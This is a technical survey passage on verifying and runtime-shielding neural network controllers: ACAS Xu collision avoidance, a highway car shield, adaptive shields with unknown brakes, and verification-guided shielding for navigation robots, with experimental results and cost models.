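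Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed networks trained on an early version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions, refining the grid when a proof failed. They eventually found collisions that also occur in the original system without rounding.

### Bounding the probability of a near miss

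A yes-or-no proof fails if any sequence of accelerations leads to a near mid-air collision, however unlikely it is. Katz, Julian and colleagues instead computed an upper bound on the probability. For a cell c of the state space, the bound is

> P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ of P(c′)

The first maximum is over all advisories a that the network might issue somewhere in the cell. The sum is over the possible responses of the two aircraft, where response i has probability pᵢ, and the last maximum is over all cells c′ that this response could lead to. P is 1 in every cell that overlaps a near mid-air collision. The true probability can't exceed this bound, because the calculation uses the worst case wherever there is uncertainty.

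Large cells can make the bound useless. In a test with an intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the bound started at 1 and fell to 0.0268 after the program split cells where the choice of next cell or advisory made a large difference.

The calculation for the full problem took about 10 days on nine processor cores. From any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605. If both aircraft start in level flight with no earlier alert, it is below 0.0473. The bounds cover the "clear of conflict" advisory and intruders that climb or descend. The model assumes the pilot responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

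Most of the risk of up to 1 in 17 seems to come from the assumed pilot behaviour and not from the networks, since the original table's estimated probabilities were only slightly lower under the same model. The bound can't show that a shield is redundant, because it allows for some unsafe advisories. A shield couldn't remove all of this risk either, because the pilot may do the opposite of the shield's advisory.

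### Recent work on the same networks

The networks remain popular test problems, but recent studies often examine single decisions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the drone networks to test ways of shortening a verifier's proofs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that such a network outputs "clear of conflict" when it shouldn't. In its comparison, one method timed out on every network, although each has only five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Neither study follows an encounter over time, so neither closes the gaps in the VerSAILLE result.

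ACAS X still uses the table. Katz, Moss and colleagues write that researchers have explored neural networks as a way to compress it, and they expect that certifying systems with such networks will require new regulatory processes.

### Using the counterexamples as a map

Mosaic finds every region that contains a violation, so an aircraft could carry a list of these regions and switch to a fallback whenever it entered one. For the "descend" network, however, this would mean storing and searching 49,428 regions. Evaluating the explicit monitor formula would check the proposed advisory directly. Because there is only one decision per second, skipping this check in certified regions would also save little computing time.

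The map is more useful for retraining, because it shows where the network needs more or better examples. Teuber and colleagues retrained a car controller this way, which the next section covers, but they did not retrain the aircraft networks. Those networks learn from the table, which can also be wrong. Jeannin and colleagues had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. If the table's advisory violates the monitor formula in some region, more training on the table would only train the network to repeat the error. Designers would first have to correct those entries or recompute the table with different penalties.

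*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) avoids retraining by building a constraint into the network, so that it can't output an advisory that would make it impossible to guarantee safety later. In a test on VerticalCAS, the constraint didn't reduce accuracy compared with an ordinary network.

Christensen and colleagues built a different fallback by comparing new VerticalCAS networks with the table at all 36 million grid points and storing the correct advisory wherever the two disagreed. On average, the networks were right at 97.77% of the points, which left about 800,000 corrections. At runtime, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks for a correction before it uses the network. The networks and corrections take up 223 megabytes, only 1.4 of which are for the networks. A more compact file format could reduce the total to an estimated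 20 megabytes. Each decision takes about 46 microseconds on a desktop processor.

This *safety net* reproduces the table exactly at every grid point, but this doesn't prove that the table's advisories are safe. It also doesn't cover the states between grid points, where the original system interpolates between scores instead of rounding. Christensen and colleagues warn that the real system would need far more storage. They estimate about 130 million grid points for each part of the vertical system for large aircraft, compared with 4 million in VerticalCAS.

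## A highway car: one safety formula used as a shield and as a proof

The aircraft study used its monitor formula only to check networks before deployment. Prebet and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, derived a formula for a highway car and used it both as a shield and as the specification for a proof. The task comes from a challenge for the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods. A neural network drives a car in a simulator called highway-env and must avoid hitting the car in front. On a single lane, it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

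### Deriving the safe distance

The network makes a decision at least once every T seconds, but the car in front can brake or accelerate at any time. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as possible until it stops. The following car must be able to stop behind it, even if its brakes are only as strong as the specification guarantees.

Let v be the following car's speed and b its weakest guaranteed braking. Let w be the front car's speed and c its strongest possible braking. If both cars brake now, they need distances of v²/(2b) and w²/(2c) to stop, so the gap between them has to be larger than

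> v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

For example, if both cars travel at 20 m/s, with b = 4 m/s² and c = 5 m/s², the stopping distances are 50 and 40 metres, so the gap must be more than 10 metres.

This is enough if the following car brakes immediately. If it does something else, it may not start braking until the next decision, T seconds later. With acceleration a, it first covers a distance of

> d = vT + aT²/2

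and reaches a speed of v + aT. From there it needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The two distances add up to

> v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b) · d

so the required gap grows by (1 + a/b) · d. With one decision per second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the example gives:

| Action | Extra distance | Gap must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | none | 10 m |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 30 m |
| Accelerate | 31.5 m | 41.5 m |

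A car that brakes gently and stops before the next decision needs a separate rule, because the formula would otherwise count it as rolling backwards for the rest of the second. For example, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 2 m/s travels 0.67 metres, but the formula gives only 0.625.

Together, these conditions form the monitor formula. The set I consists of the states in which the gap is large enough for braking. Every allowed action leads back into I, so braking is always available as a fallback. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the proof in about 15 seconds. The proof covers a trip of any length and holds even if the reaction time and brakes vary within their limits during the trip.

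Prebet and colleagues also proved the case of a car with another car behind it. The worst case is that the rear car accelerates, and the fallback is to accelerate too. The same derivation works because, to an observer moving at the speed limit, both cars seem to travel backwards and a car that reaches the speed limit seems to stop.

### Three ways to use the formula

Suppose the gap is 35 metres, and the network scores accelerating highest, then holding speed, then braking. The formula rules out accelerating but allows the other two.

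VeriPhy would brake, because it replaces every rejected action with the fallback. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) introduced VeriPhy to turn a proved model into a program for a real machine. Besides shielding the controller, the program checks after every action whether the new sensor readings fit the model of the environment, and signals an error if they don't.

In the example, a robot in a corridor may drive at up to V metres per second only if the nearest obstacle is at least εV metres away, where ε is the longest possible time until the next decision. If V is 0.5 m/s and ε is 0.2 seconds, that distance is 10 centimetres. In the model, the robot can stop instantly, which is realistic enough because it is slow compared with its braking power. After each action, the program checks that the robot hasn't moved faster than V.

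Processors round numbers, so VeriPhy calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact values. If rounding leaves the result of the test uncertain, the fallback is still available. A verified compiler then produces the machine code, so the safety proof also covers the program that runs. Users still have to trust the core of the proof software and an arithmetic solver, and make sure that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the shield's memory. For the highway car, Prebet and colleagues used a simpler Python version without the verified compilation.

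Justified Speculative Control would hold the speed, because it picks the highest-scoring action that the formula allows. Fulton and Platzer (2018) developed this method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, and it applies during and after training. It enforces the formula only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. Otherwise, the agent stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model covers.

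The formula can also serve as the specification for VerSAILLE, the method from the aircraft study. A verifier would then report the state with the 35-metre gap as a counterexample before the car drove. Because the network outputs scores rather than accelerations, Prebet and colleagues first had to prove that translating the scores into accelerations stays within the model. They also removed quantities the network doesn't receive, such as clock times, and proved that the shorter formula is equivalent under their assumptions.

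### A network that passed its tests and failed verification

The first network had two layers of 256 units and trained in the simulator's default traffic. Prebet and colleagues tested it in 1,000 runs with ordinary traffic and 1,000 in which the front car made an emergency stop. In the emergency stops, the following car had only its weakest braking. Every run started in I, so a crash was always avoidable:

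| Front car | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With Justified Speculative Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 0% crashes, reward 17.63 | 0% crashes, reward 16.72 | 0% crashes, reward 17.63 |
| Emergency stop | 99.6% crashes, reward 5.44 | 0% crashes, reward 16.47 | 0% crashes, reward 16.47 |

In default traffic, VeriPhy reduced the reward by about 5%, while Justified Speculative Control left it unchanged. The difference probably comes from Justified Speculative Control's milder corrections, since it held the speed in 6.3% of the time steps and VeriPhy never did.

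The verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions for a network that seemed safe when judged by default traffic alone. The check took 3.6 hours and covered a road with one other car. Prebet and colleagues then simulated runs from one state in each region. They observed 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking would have avoided all 538 crashes in default traffic.

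The formula guards against the worst case, so most regions didn't lead to a crash. A car that accelerates at a gap of 35 metres violates the formula, but it crashes only if the front car brakes hard soon afterwards and its own brakes are weak.

The network hadn't learned to brake in time because it rarely had to during training. The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model and hardly ever brake hard. The brakes on the car the network controlled always worked at full strength, although the specification allows weaker ones. The simulator also seems to start runs from a small part of the possible states.

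Prebet and colleagues used these findings to train a second network. They started 80% of the training runs in I and gave the front car a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They fixed the braking of both cars at 5 m/s² and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units, which made it easier to verify.

This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. Its reward was 16.08, close to the first network's reward with a shield. But the verifier, which now checked traffic of two to five cars, still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

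A thousand runs without a crash suggest a crash rate below about 0.3%, but only for runs that start the way the test runs did. The verifier found dangerous starting states that random sampling had missed. The two region counts aren't directly comparable because the networks, the traffic and the brakes differed. Neither network passed verification, so both need the shield.

### Where the simulator and the model disagreed

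The case study came with ready-made networks, but their "brake" command could make the car accelerate. The command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s and the target was 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. Prebet and colleagues therefore had to change the simulator's settings and train their own networks.

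With the original command, a shield could have selected "brake" and the car could still have hit the one in front. A proof would not have ruled out this collision either, because it would have shown only that the network selected "brake" in time.

The simulator also sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the limit. The model excludes such speeds, and Justified Speculative Control stops enforcing the formula when the model doesn't apply, so Prebet and colleagues widened the permitted speed range to keep the shield on. They had already relaxed the shield's check of the environment, since the full check would have disabled it in most of the state space. The verification also covers only speeds within the limits, so if a verified network runs without a monitor, nothing detects when the car leaves the range of the proof.

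When Prebet and colleagues replaced the second network's actions with an emergency stop, the car crashed 181 times in default traffic and 40 times behind a braking car, even though the safety proof rules these crashes out. The cause was the simulator's *Euler approximation*, which calculates motion in short steps instead of continuously.

Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s towards a stationary car 40.5 metres ahead. It should stop after 40 metres. But if the simulator runs in steps of a tenth of a second, and in each step moves the car at its old speed before reducing the speed, the car travels 41 metres and crashes. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it travels 40.1 metres and stops in time.

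Finer steps eliminated these artificial crashes, while the crashes caused by the network almost always remained. A shield couldn't have prevented the artificial crashes, because braking was already the best action available, and a network with a complete proof would have crashed in the same way.

Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct because it follows the written specification, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong. They consider highway-env, as it stands, unsuitable for training safe car controllers. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that offline proofs assume that the model and the training environment represent the real environment well. Runtime monitors can check this assumption. A car with a fully verified network would therefore still benefit from VeriPhy's check of the sensor readings, even if the network's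 actions no longer needed checking.

### A second shield for the same challenge

Shields can also fail because they lack information. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested a different shield on the case study's ready-made networks. Their shield uses a standard safe distance from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, which assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can until the next decision, whatever action the network chose. In the example above, this distance is 41.5 metres for every action, so at 35 metres the shield would brake even if the network chose to hold speed.

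Without the shield, there were 210 crashes in 400 runs, 200 of them with networks that had been rewarded for crashing. With it, there was one crash in 800 runs. That crash happened on a three-lane road, where the system could observe only the four nearest cars ahead. The car in its own lane came into view too late for a shield that acted once per second. There were no crashes when the shield acted twice per second.

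The shield changed between 15% and 63% of the actions, depending on the network and the rules. It added at most about 6 seconds to a run with 200 decisions, or roughly 30 milliseconds per decision.

A stricter version of the shield always required the gap that a car at top speed needs behind a stationary one. It also prevented every crash, but with the normal network the car covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without a shield. The shield slowed the car until no other car was in view and then stopped intervening, after which the network brought the car to a halt. This version could forbid dangerous actions but had no rule for speeding up again. With another version that had such a rule, the car covered 1,440 metres without a crash.

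### Reasons to prefer a proof

Prebet and colleagues argue that a verified network can run without a monitor. For this car, removing the monitor would save very little computation, because evaluating the formula takes only a few multiplications and comparisons. Prebet and colleagues see a further advantage for systems with no obvious fallback or with continuous actions. Justified Speculative Control can go through three possible actions in order of their scores, but it can't do this with infinitely many accelerations. Verification also helps with diagnosis. In the highway networks, it exposed dangerous behaviour that a thousand test runs had missed.

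The argument about fallbacks is weaker than it appears. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* that designers must prove that a safe action always exists, and that this proof already requires them to describe one. Their shield for a train allows any acceleration within a range and uses full braking as its fallback, so a shield of this kind can handle continuous actions. Verification still has an advantage when nobody can describe a fallback, because a network that passes verification supplies an allowed action in every state.

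### When the brakes are unknown

Engineers have to give the highway shield a value for the weakest possible braking in advance. If they know little about the brakes, they have to assume very weak ones, and the car keeps an unnecessarily large distance. Feng and colleagues built *adaptive shields*, which start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in.

In their main example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is

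> θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown. With full braking at B, the shield can rely on a deceleration of only

> b = θ_low · B − φ_high

where θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high is an upper bound on φ. The rest of the shield resembles the one for the car, with a fixed stopping point in place of the front car.

Suppose B is 1 m/s², and the initial bounds are that θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.2. The train can then rely on a deceleration of 0.4 m/s², so at 30 m/s it needs 1,125 metres to stop. If measurements raise the first bound to 0.85 and lower the second to 0.1, it can rely on 0.75 m/s² and needs only 600 metres. Tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive. The designers prove offline that the shield is safe for any correct bounds, so the train doesn't need a new proof when the bounds change.

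The measurements are noisy, so every bound has some chance of being wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the permitted chance of error is one in a million, a single measurement needs a margin of 0.48 m/s². The average of 100 independent measurements needs only 0.048 m/s². Each new bound uses part of a *safety budget*, the total permitted probability of failure. Once the agent has used the whole budget, it keeps the last bounds. A run of any length is therefore safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

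This guarantee would fail if the agent could pick the measurements that happened to look favourable. The agent therefore has to choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, and it can't reuse a measurement in a later step. Within these rules, it can learn when to use its budget and how many measurements to combine.

Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones and with no shield. In the train experiments, the unknown was the slope of the track. The shield assumed that the slope changed only gradually, so a measurement at one point also limited the slope nearby. In a version of the aircraft problem, the agent had to work out whether an intruder was following collision avoidance rules. The table gives average rewards after training:

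| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft with an unknown intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

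Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shields recovered much of the reward that the fixed ones lost, and nearly all of it in the aircraft task. The robot could succeed only with an adaptive shield, because it had to find the bridge before the shield could let it cross the river. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

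Shielding added less than 15% to the training time. On the hilly route, it took 2.44 milliseconds per step, including 2.38 milliseconds to estimate the bounds. The human effort was larger, since someone had to write a model and prove it safe. Of 32 proof obligations across the tasks, 27 needed little or no human guidance, and an experienced user could prove the other five in under an hour.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that encounter unknown obstacles. Its method computes basic shields in advance and adapts them as obstacles appear. The paper proves that the robot always has a safe action when it switches shields. In the experiments, the robots were safe in every run.

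Verifying the network is harder to combine with this kind of learning than using an adaptive shield, which only has to put the new bounds into its formula. A network that passes verification for the weakest possible brakes is also safe with better ones, but it has to stay within the same cautious limits as a fixed shield. Verifying a new network whenever the estimates improve would take hours each time if it were as slow as for the highway car. Designers could instead give the network the current bounds as extra inputs and verify it for all of them at once. That would make the verifier's task larger, and neither Prebet and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tried it.

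## Navigation robots shielded only where verification fails

The highway shield is fast enough to leave on all the time, but other shields are much slower. In experiments by Corsi and colleagues, simulated robots took between 4 and 40 times as long with a shield as without one. Their method, verification-guided shielding, establishes before deployment where the network's own actions are safe and runs the shield only in the rest of the input space.

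### Unsafe inputs that the trials missed

Corsi and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In Particle World, an agent crosses a two-dimensional arena to reach a target. It measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, and its network picks one direction and a step length. If the network outputs 0.8 for "up", the agent moves 0.8 × 0.055 = 0.044 units up, which is a violation if an obstacle is closer than that. In Mapless Navigation, a robot crosses an unknown arena using seven laser distance readings, and it can drive and turn at the same time.

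Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 networks for each task, varying only the random starting weights. The five best Particle World networks reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials, and none collided with anything in 100 trials. Yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of networks they analysed was safe on the whole input space.

In another test, the same five networks had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of trials, a network with a 0.33% rate would complete 100 trials without a collision 72% of the time, so the clean record was weak evidence of safety.

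However, not every unsafe input is a real danger. Particle World has only five maps, so each agent position has at most five possible sets of distance readings. The verifier considers every combination of position and readings, most of which never occur on these maps. Because the verifier includes these combinations, a certificate for a region also holds on maps the agent has never seen.

### Dividing the input space

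The first step is to divide the input space into boxes with ε-ProVe, an algorithm that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. It runs the network on thousands of random inputs from a box, then labels the box safe if all the outputs are safe, or unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size.

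The second car in front of the wall, whose decisions are safe beyond 0.4, makes a simple example. Suppose the algorithm starts with positions from 0 to 1 and always splits in the middle:

1. The range from 0.5 to 1 is safe, and the range from 0 to 0.5 is mixed.
2. Of the mixed half, 0 to 0.25 is unsafe, and 0.25 to 0.5 is mixed.
3. Two more splits show that 0.25 to 0.375 is unsafe and 0.4375 to 0.5 is safe.
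4. If the algorithm stops here, 0.375 to 0.4375 remains mixed, and the shield has to cover it.

The resulting safe region begins at 0.4375 instead of 0.4, so it leaves out a thin strip of safe states. A smaller minimum size would make this strip thinner.

Sampling can also miss a violation. A box that is 0.02% unsafe passes a test with 3,500 samples about half the time. Marzari and colleagues therefore guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that every box labelled safe is at least 99.5% safe by volume. About 1,400 samples would be enough for a single box, but they used 3,500 so that the guarantee holds for up to 10,000 boxes at once.

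The robot may spend much of its time in the remaining 0.5% of the input space, so the share of its decisions that are safe may be lower than 99.5%. When the space has many dimensions, that remainder can also be wide in every one of them. Mapless Navigation has nine inputs, and a corner block that extends 55% of the way along every side of a nine-dimensional box takes up less than 0.5% of the box's volume.

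In practice, ε-ProVe was more accurate than its guarantee requires. Marzari and colleagues checked 252 of its safe boxes with an exact method and found violations in two, covering less than 0.05% of each. For one small network, ε-ProVe certified 78.5% of the input space in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%.

The second step removes the remaining uncertainty by using Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, to check every box that ε-ProVe labelled safe. Any box where Marabou finds a violation is relabelled unsafe. The boxes already labelled unsafe need no check because their samples include violations. In Particle World, splitting took 4 to 8 minutes per network, while Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours. Running ε-ProVe first avoids using Marabou on boxes where random inputs easily reveal a violation.

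At this point, Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average. A robot that compared its current input with every box could lose more time than it saved by skipping the shield. In the third step, a clustering algorithm therefore merges nearby unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. Suppose the unsafe ranges of a single input are 0.10 to 0.12, 0.13 to 0.15 and 0.40 to 0.41. Merging the first two leaves two ranges to check and increases their total width from 0.05 to 0.06. Merging all three leaves one range of width 0.31, most of which is safe.

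Such a merger adds running time but does not make the robot less safe. In the safe states that it adds to the unsafe set, the shield checks the action and leaves it unchanged. Merging never removes a state from the unsafe set, so it cannot cause the more dangerous error of skipping the shield in an unsafe state.

The fourth step is to write the unsafe regions as one logical formula and simplify it. This took under a minute per network, but checking the formula was slightly slower than going through the list of regions, so Corsi and colleagues left the formula out of their timed runs.

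In the fifth step, they compute the shield and deploy it with the network. At every time step, the system looks up whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and runs the shield only if it does.

### How much time it saved

In Particle World, the full shield multiplied the running time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. With verification-guided shielding, the shield was active in 29% to 45% of the steps, and the multiplier fell to between 13 and 22.

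Even a 5% intervention rate is surprisingly high for networks that collide in fewer than 1% of trials, and Corsi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps an agent blocked by an obstacle keeps proposing the same step, like the second car at 0.3, so that a single near-collision leads to many interventions.

In Mapless Navigation, the overhead fell from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6. These results have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee, because Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact check with Marabou to save time. That check would have run before deployment, so it could have slowed the robot only by relabelling some boxes as unsafe.

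The Mapless Navigation networks also varied in how often they needed the shield. It was active in 62% of the steps with one network and 1.3% with another, though only the random seed was different. A designer who has trained 250 networks could save a lot of time by choosing one that rarely needs the shield.

### A cost model for partial shielding

A simple model explains most of these savings. Let one evaluation of the policy take one unit of time, and let S be the overhead of a full shield, so that each activation costs S − 1. If the shield is active in a fraction f of the steps, and looking up the region costs m, the overhead is about

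> 1 + f(S − 1) + m

For the Particle World network with seed 12, S is 40 and f is 0.286, so the model predicts 12.2 before the cost of the lookup. The measured overhead was 14.1, which leaves 1.9 for m. The same calculation for all ten networks gives:

| Task and seed | Full shield | Steps with shield active | Predicted without lookup | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, 12 | 40.0 | 28.6% | 12.2 | 14.1 | 1.9 |
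| Particle World, 66 | 32.5 | 32.4% | 11.2 | 13.1 | 1.9 |
| Particle World, 239 | 36.3 | 44.5% | 16.7 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| Particle World, 251 | 31.1 | 37.6% | 12.3 | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| Particle World, 258 | 35.5 | 33.8% | 12.7 | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| Mapless Navigation, 104 | 4.8 | 61.7% | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Mapless Navigation, 225 | 4.4 | 53.1% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Mapless Navigation, 239 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
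| Mapless Navigation, 243 | 4.5 | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Mapless Navigation, 310 | 4.6 | 3.4% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The lookup probably accounts for only part of the difference. Corsi and colleagues measured whole episodes, and the number of steps in an episode can change with the shield. An activation in an unsafe region may also take longer than average, since the shield has to compute a replacement action more often there. With seed 12, a full shield changed 9.6% of the actions it checked. If the partial shield made the same interventions, it changed about a third of the actions it checked.

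Partial shielding is faster than a full shield if 1 + f(S − 1) + m is less than S, or

> m < (1 − f)(S − 1)

With seed 12, the advantage disappears if the lookup takes longer than 27.8 policy evaluations. An unclustered list of 60,000 boxes would exceed this limit. The robot needs at least 60,000 comparisons to establish that an input lies in none of the boxes, while the network has 448 weights. If a comparison takes as long as a multiplication, the lookup takes longer than 100 policy evaluations. A search tree that followed the original splits might be faster than either list, since a balanced tree with 60,000 boxes is about 16 levels deep. Corsi and colleagues don't report trying one.

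By the same condition, a shield that adds little running time should stay on everywhere. If it adds only 10% and f is 0.3, turning it off in verified regions saves time only if the lookup takes less than 7% of the time of a policy evaluation.

The overheads are high partly because Corsi and colleagues gave each shield 1,000 logical formulas. They write that this number affects the absolute overhead but not the relative gain, which is true only while the shield is much slower than the lookup. If fewer formulas reduced the full shield's overhead with seed 12 from 40 to 3, with f and m unchanged, the partial shield would have an overhead of about 3.5 and be slower than the full one.

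A more precise map of the unsafe regions could save more time. Every intervention must happen in an unsafe region, so f can't be lower than the intervention rate. With seed 12, lowering f from 28.6% to 9.6% would reduce the overhead to about 4.7 plus the lookup.

These savings apply to the average step. In an unsafe region, the robot has to evaluate the policy, look up the region and run the shield, which takes about 42 units with seed 12, compared with 40 for a full shield. Partial shielding would save energy and free the processor for other work, but if every decision has to meet a fixed deadline, the robot still needs a processor fast enough for the slowest step.

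### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only single decisions, and the certified region isn't forward invariant, so the robot can move into an unsafe region at any step. In Particle World, the combination of policy and shield is still safe indefinitely because the agent, like the car in front of the wall, has no momentum and can always stand still. For a robot with a braking distance, designers would need a rule from a control envelope, like the one for the highway car.

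Someone also has to write the rules by hand. Mapless Navigation has five, and the one for obstacles straight ahead forbids any forward step longer than the front laser reading minus 0.17. But the laser beams are 30 degrees apart, so at one metre neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart, and a chair leg could fit between them. Corsi and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the robot follows the five rules, not that it never collides.

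They typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a given margin. A robot carries out the winning action however narrow its lead, so a region certified this way could still contain unsafe decisions. A designer who wants to skip the shield there would have to set the margin to zero, or reverse it so that safe actions must win by a margin.

Marabou supports only some types of network unit, which excludes several modern designs. The shield's replacement actions may also serve the task badly.

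### Replacements close to the original action

With continuous actions, a shield can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If a robot proposes a right turn of 0.5 and the limit is 0.3, the shield can turn it right by 0.3 rather than sharply left. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) built such shields in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and checked before deployment that each shield would always have a safe action available.

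This property, *realizability*, is similar to what the safety game established for the water tank. For every possible sensor reading and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action must meet all the rules. But a navigation robot has infinitely many states, and if the rules can refer freely to earlier values of a variable, a program that checks realizability may never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid this by predicting the robot's next position from its current position and action, so the rules don't have to refer to earlier values. This works only if the designers know exactly how the robot moves.

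They needed the check because their rules can conflict. With a collision rule alone, a blocked robot often moved back and forth until time ran out, so they added a rule against repeating a recent move in the same place. The shield stores a certain number of moves and treats two moves as the same if they fall in the same grid cell. After enough attempts, the two rules together may forbid every move.

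With a memory of 100 moves and the coarsest grid, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the finest grid, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that it still could. The collision tests likewise missed a problem that a proof revealed. However, the check may reject a usable shield, because it requires a permitted action even in states the robot can never reach.

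In a version of Mapless Navigation with 23 laser beams, four ordinary networks collided in 1% to 4% of runs without a shield and in none with one. Their success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points with the full set of features. A fifth network had no access to the laser readings, which made it a harder test:

| Shield for the network without laser readings | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
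| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rule | 40% | 0% |
| Collision rule and repetition rule | 47% | 1% |
| Both rules, closest permitted turn | 69% | 1% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles between the laser beams. Choosing the closest permitted turn made little difference to the ordinary networks, but raised the fifth network's success rate by 22 points, presumably because the shield had to correct that network so often.

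Computing the closest permitted action takes time, so the program has a time limit and uses any permitted action if time runs out. Kim and colleagues list real-time operation as an unsolved problem, which makes their shield a natural candidate for use only where verification fails. This would suit the collision rule but not the repetition rule, because the network's choice depends only on its current input, while the repetition rule depends on earlier moves. For any input, there is a history in which the robot has just made the move that the network proposes, so no region of inputs can be certified for the repetition rule. A designer would have to keep checking that rule everywhere or give it up in the region certified for the collision rule.

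### Better maps of the safe regions

Corsi, Kim and Fox have since used ε-ProVe and selective shielding for a small safety module in robots run by foundation models. ε-ProVe builds its map from a single tree of splits, which can break a simple region into thousands of boxes. RF-ProVe, introduced by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, builds many small trees instead.

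RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs and trains the trees to separate those with the desired output from the rest. It takes the boxes from each tree that contain only desired examples, tests each box with new samples, and discards any that fail. Skipping this test raised the share of the boxes' volume made up of inputs without the desired output from 0.3% to more than 3% in two of the three control tasks.

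The largest difference appeared in Dubins Rejoin, a simulated aircraft task. The aim was to cover 90% of the inputs for which the network chooses a particular pair of actions:

| Method | Boxes | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

PREMAP is sound, so a robot could use its boxes without further proof, but the boxes from RF-ProVe would still need an exact check. A shorter list makes the lookup faster, but each box is larger, and a single violation would disqualify the whole box. If small violations were spread over most of the 136 boxes, Marabou would reject most of the region, and the designer would have to split the boxes again.

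Maps of this kind can also help produce a forward-invariant region. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network V to mark the states from which a fixed backup controller keeps the system safe. During training, a method based on RF-ProVe looks for regions where V is wrong, either because a marked state is already unsafe or because the backup controller leads out of the marked set. Examples from these regions go into the training data. Errors in the map are harmless here because the program checks each example before using it and an exact verifier must approve the final V.

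For a robot arm with six state variables, the certified set contained 70% of the states from which the backup was safe in simulation, compared with 49% for an earlier method that searched for individual counterexamples. The new method took 29 minutes on average, and the earlier one took 133. For a model racing car, the earlier method found no certificate within its limit of 150 minutes, while the new one needed 29 minutes. But the new method certified slightly less than the earlier one for a cartpole, where boxes fit the curved boundary of the unsafe regions poorly.

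Clement and colleagues then used the racing car's certificate as a shield. The shield accepts a steering command if V marks the predicted next state as safe, and otherwise hands control to the backup. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the normal controller crashed every time, the backup alone crashed four times, and the shielded car never crashed. The shield intervened in 58% of steps on average. A real one-tenth-scale car also got past six obstacles on a track new to it.

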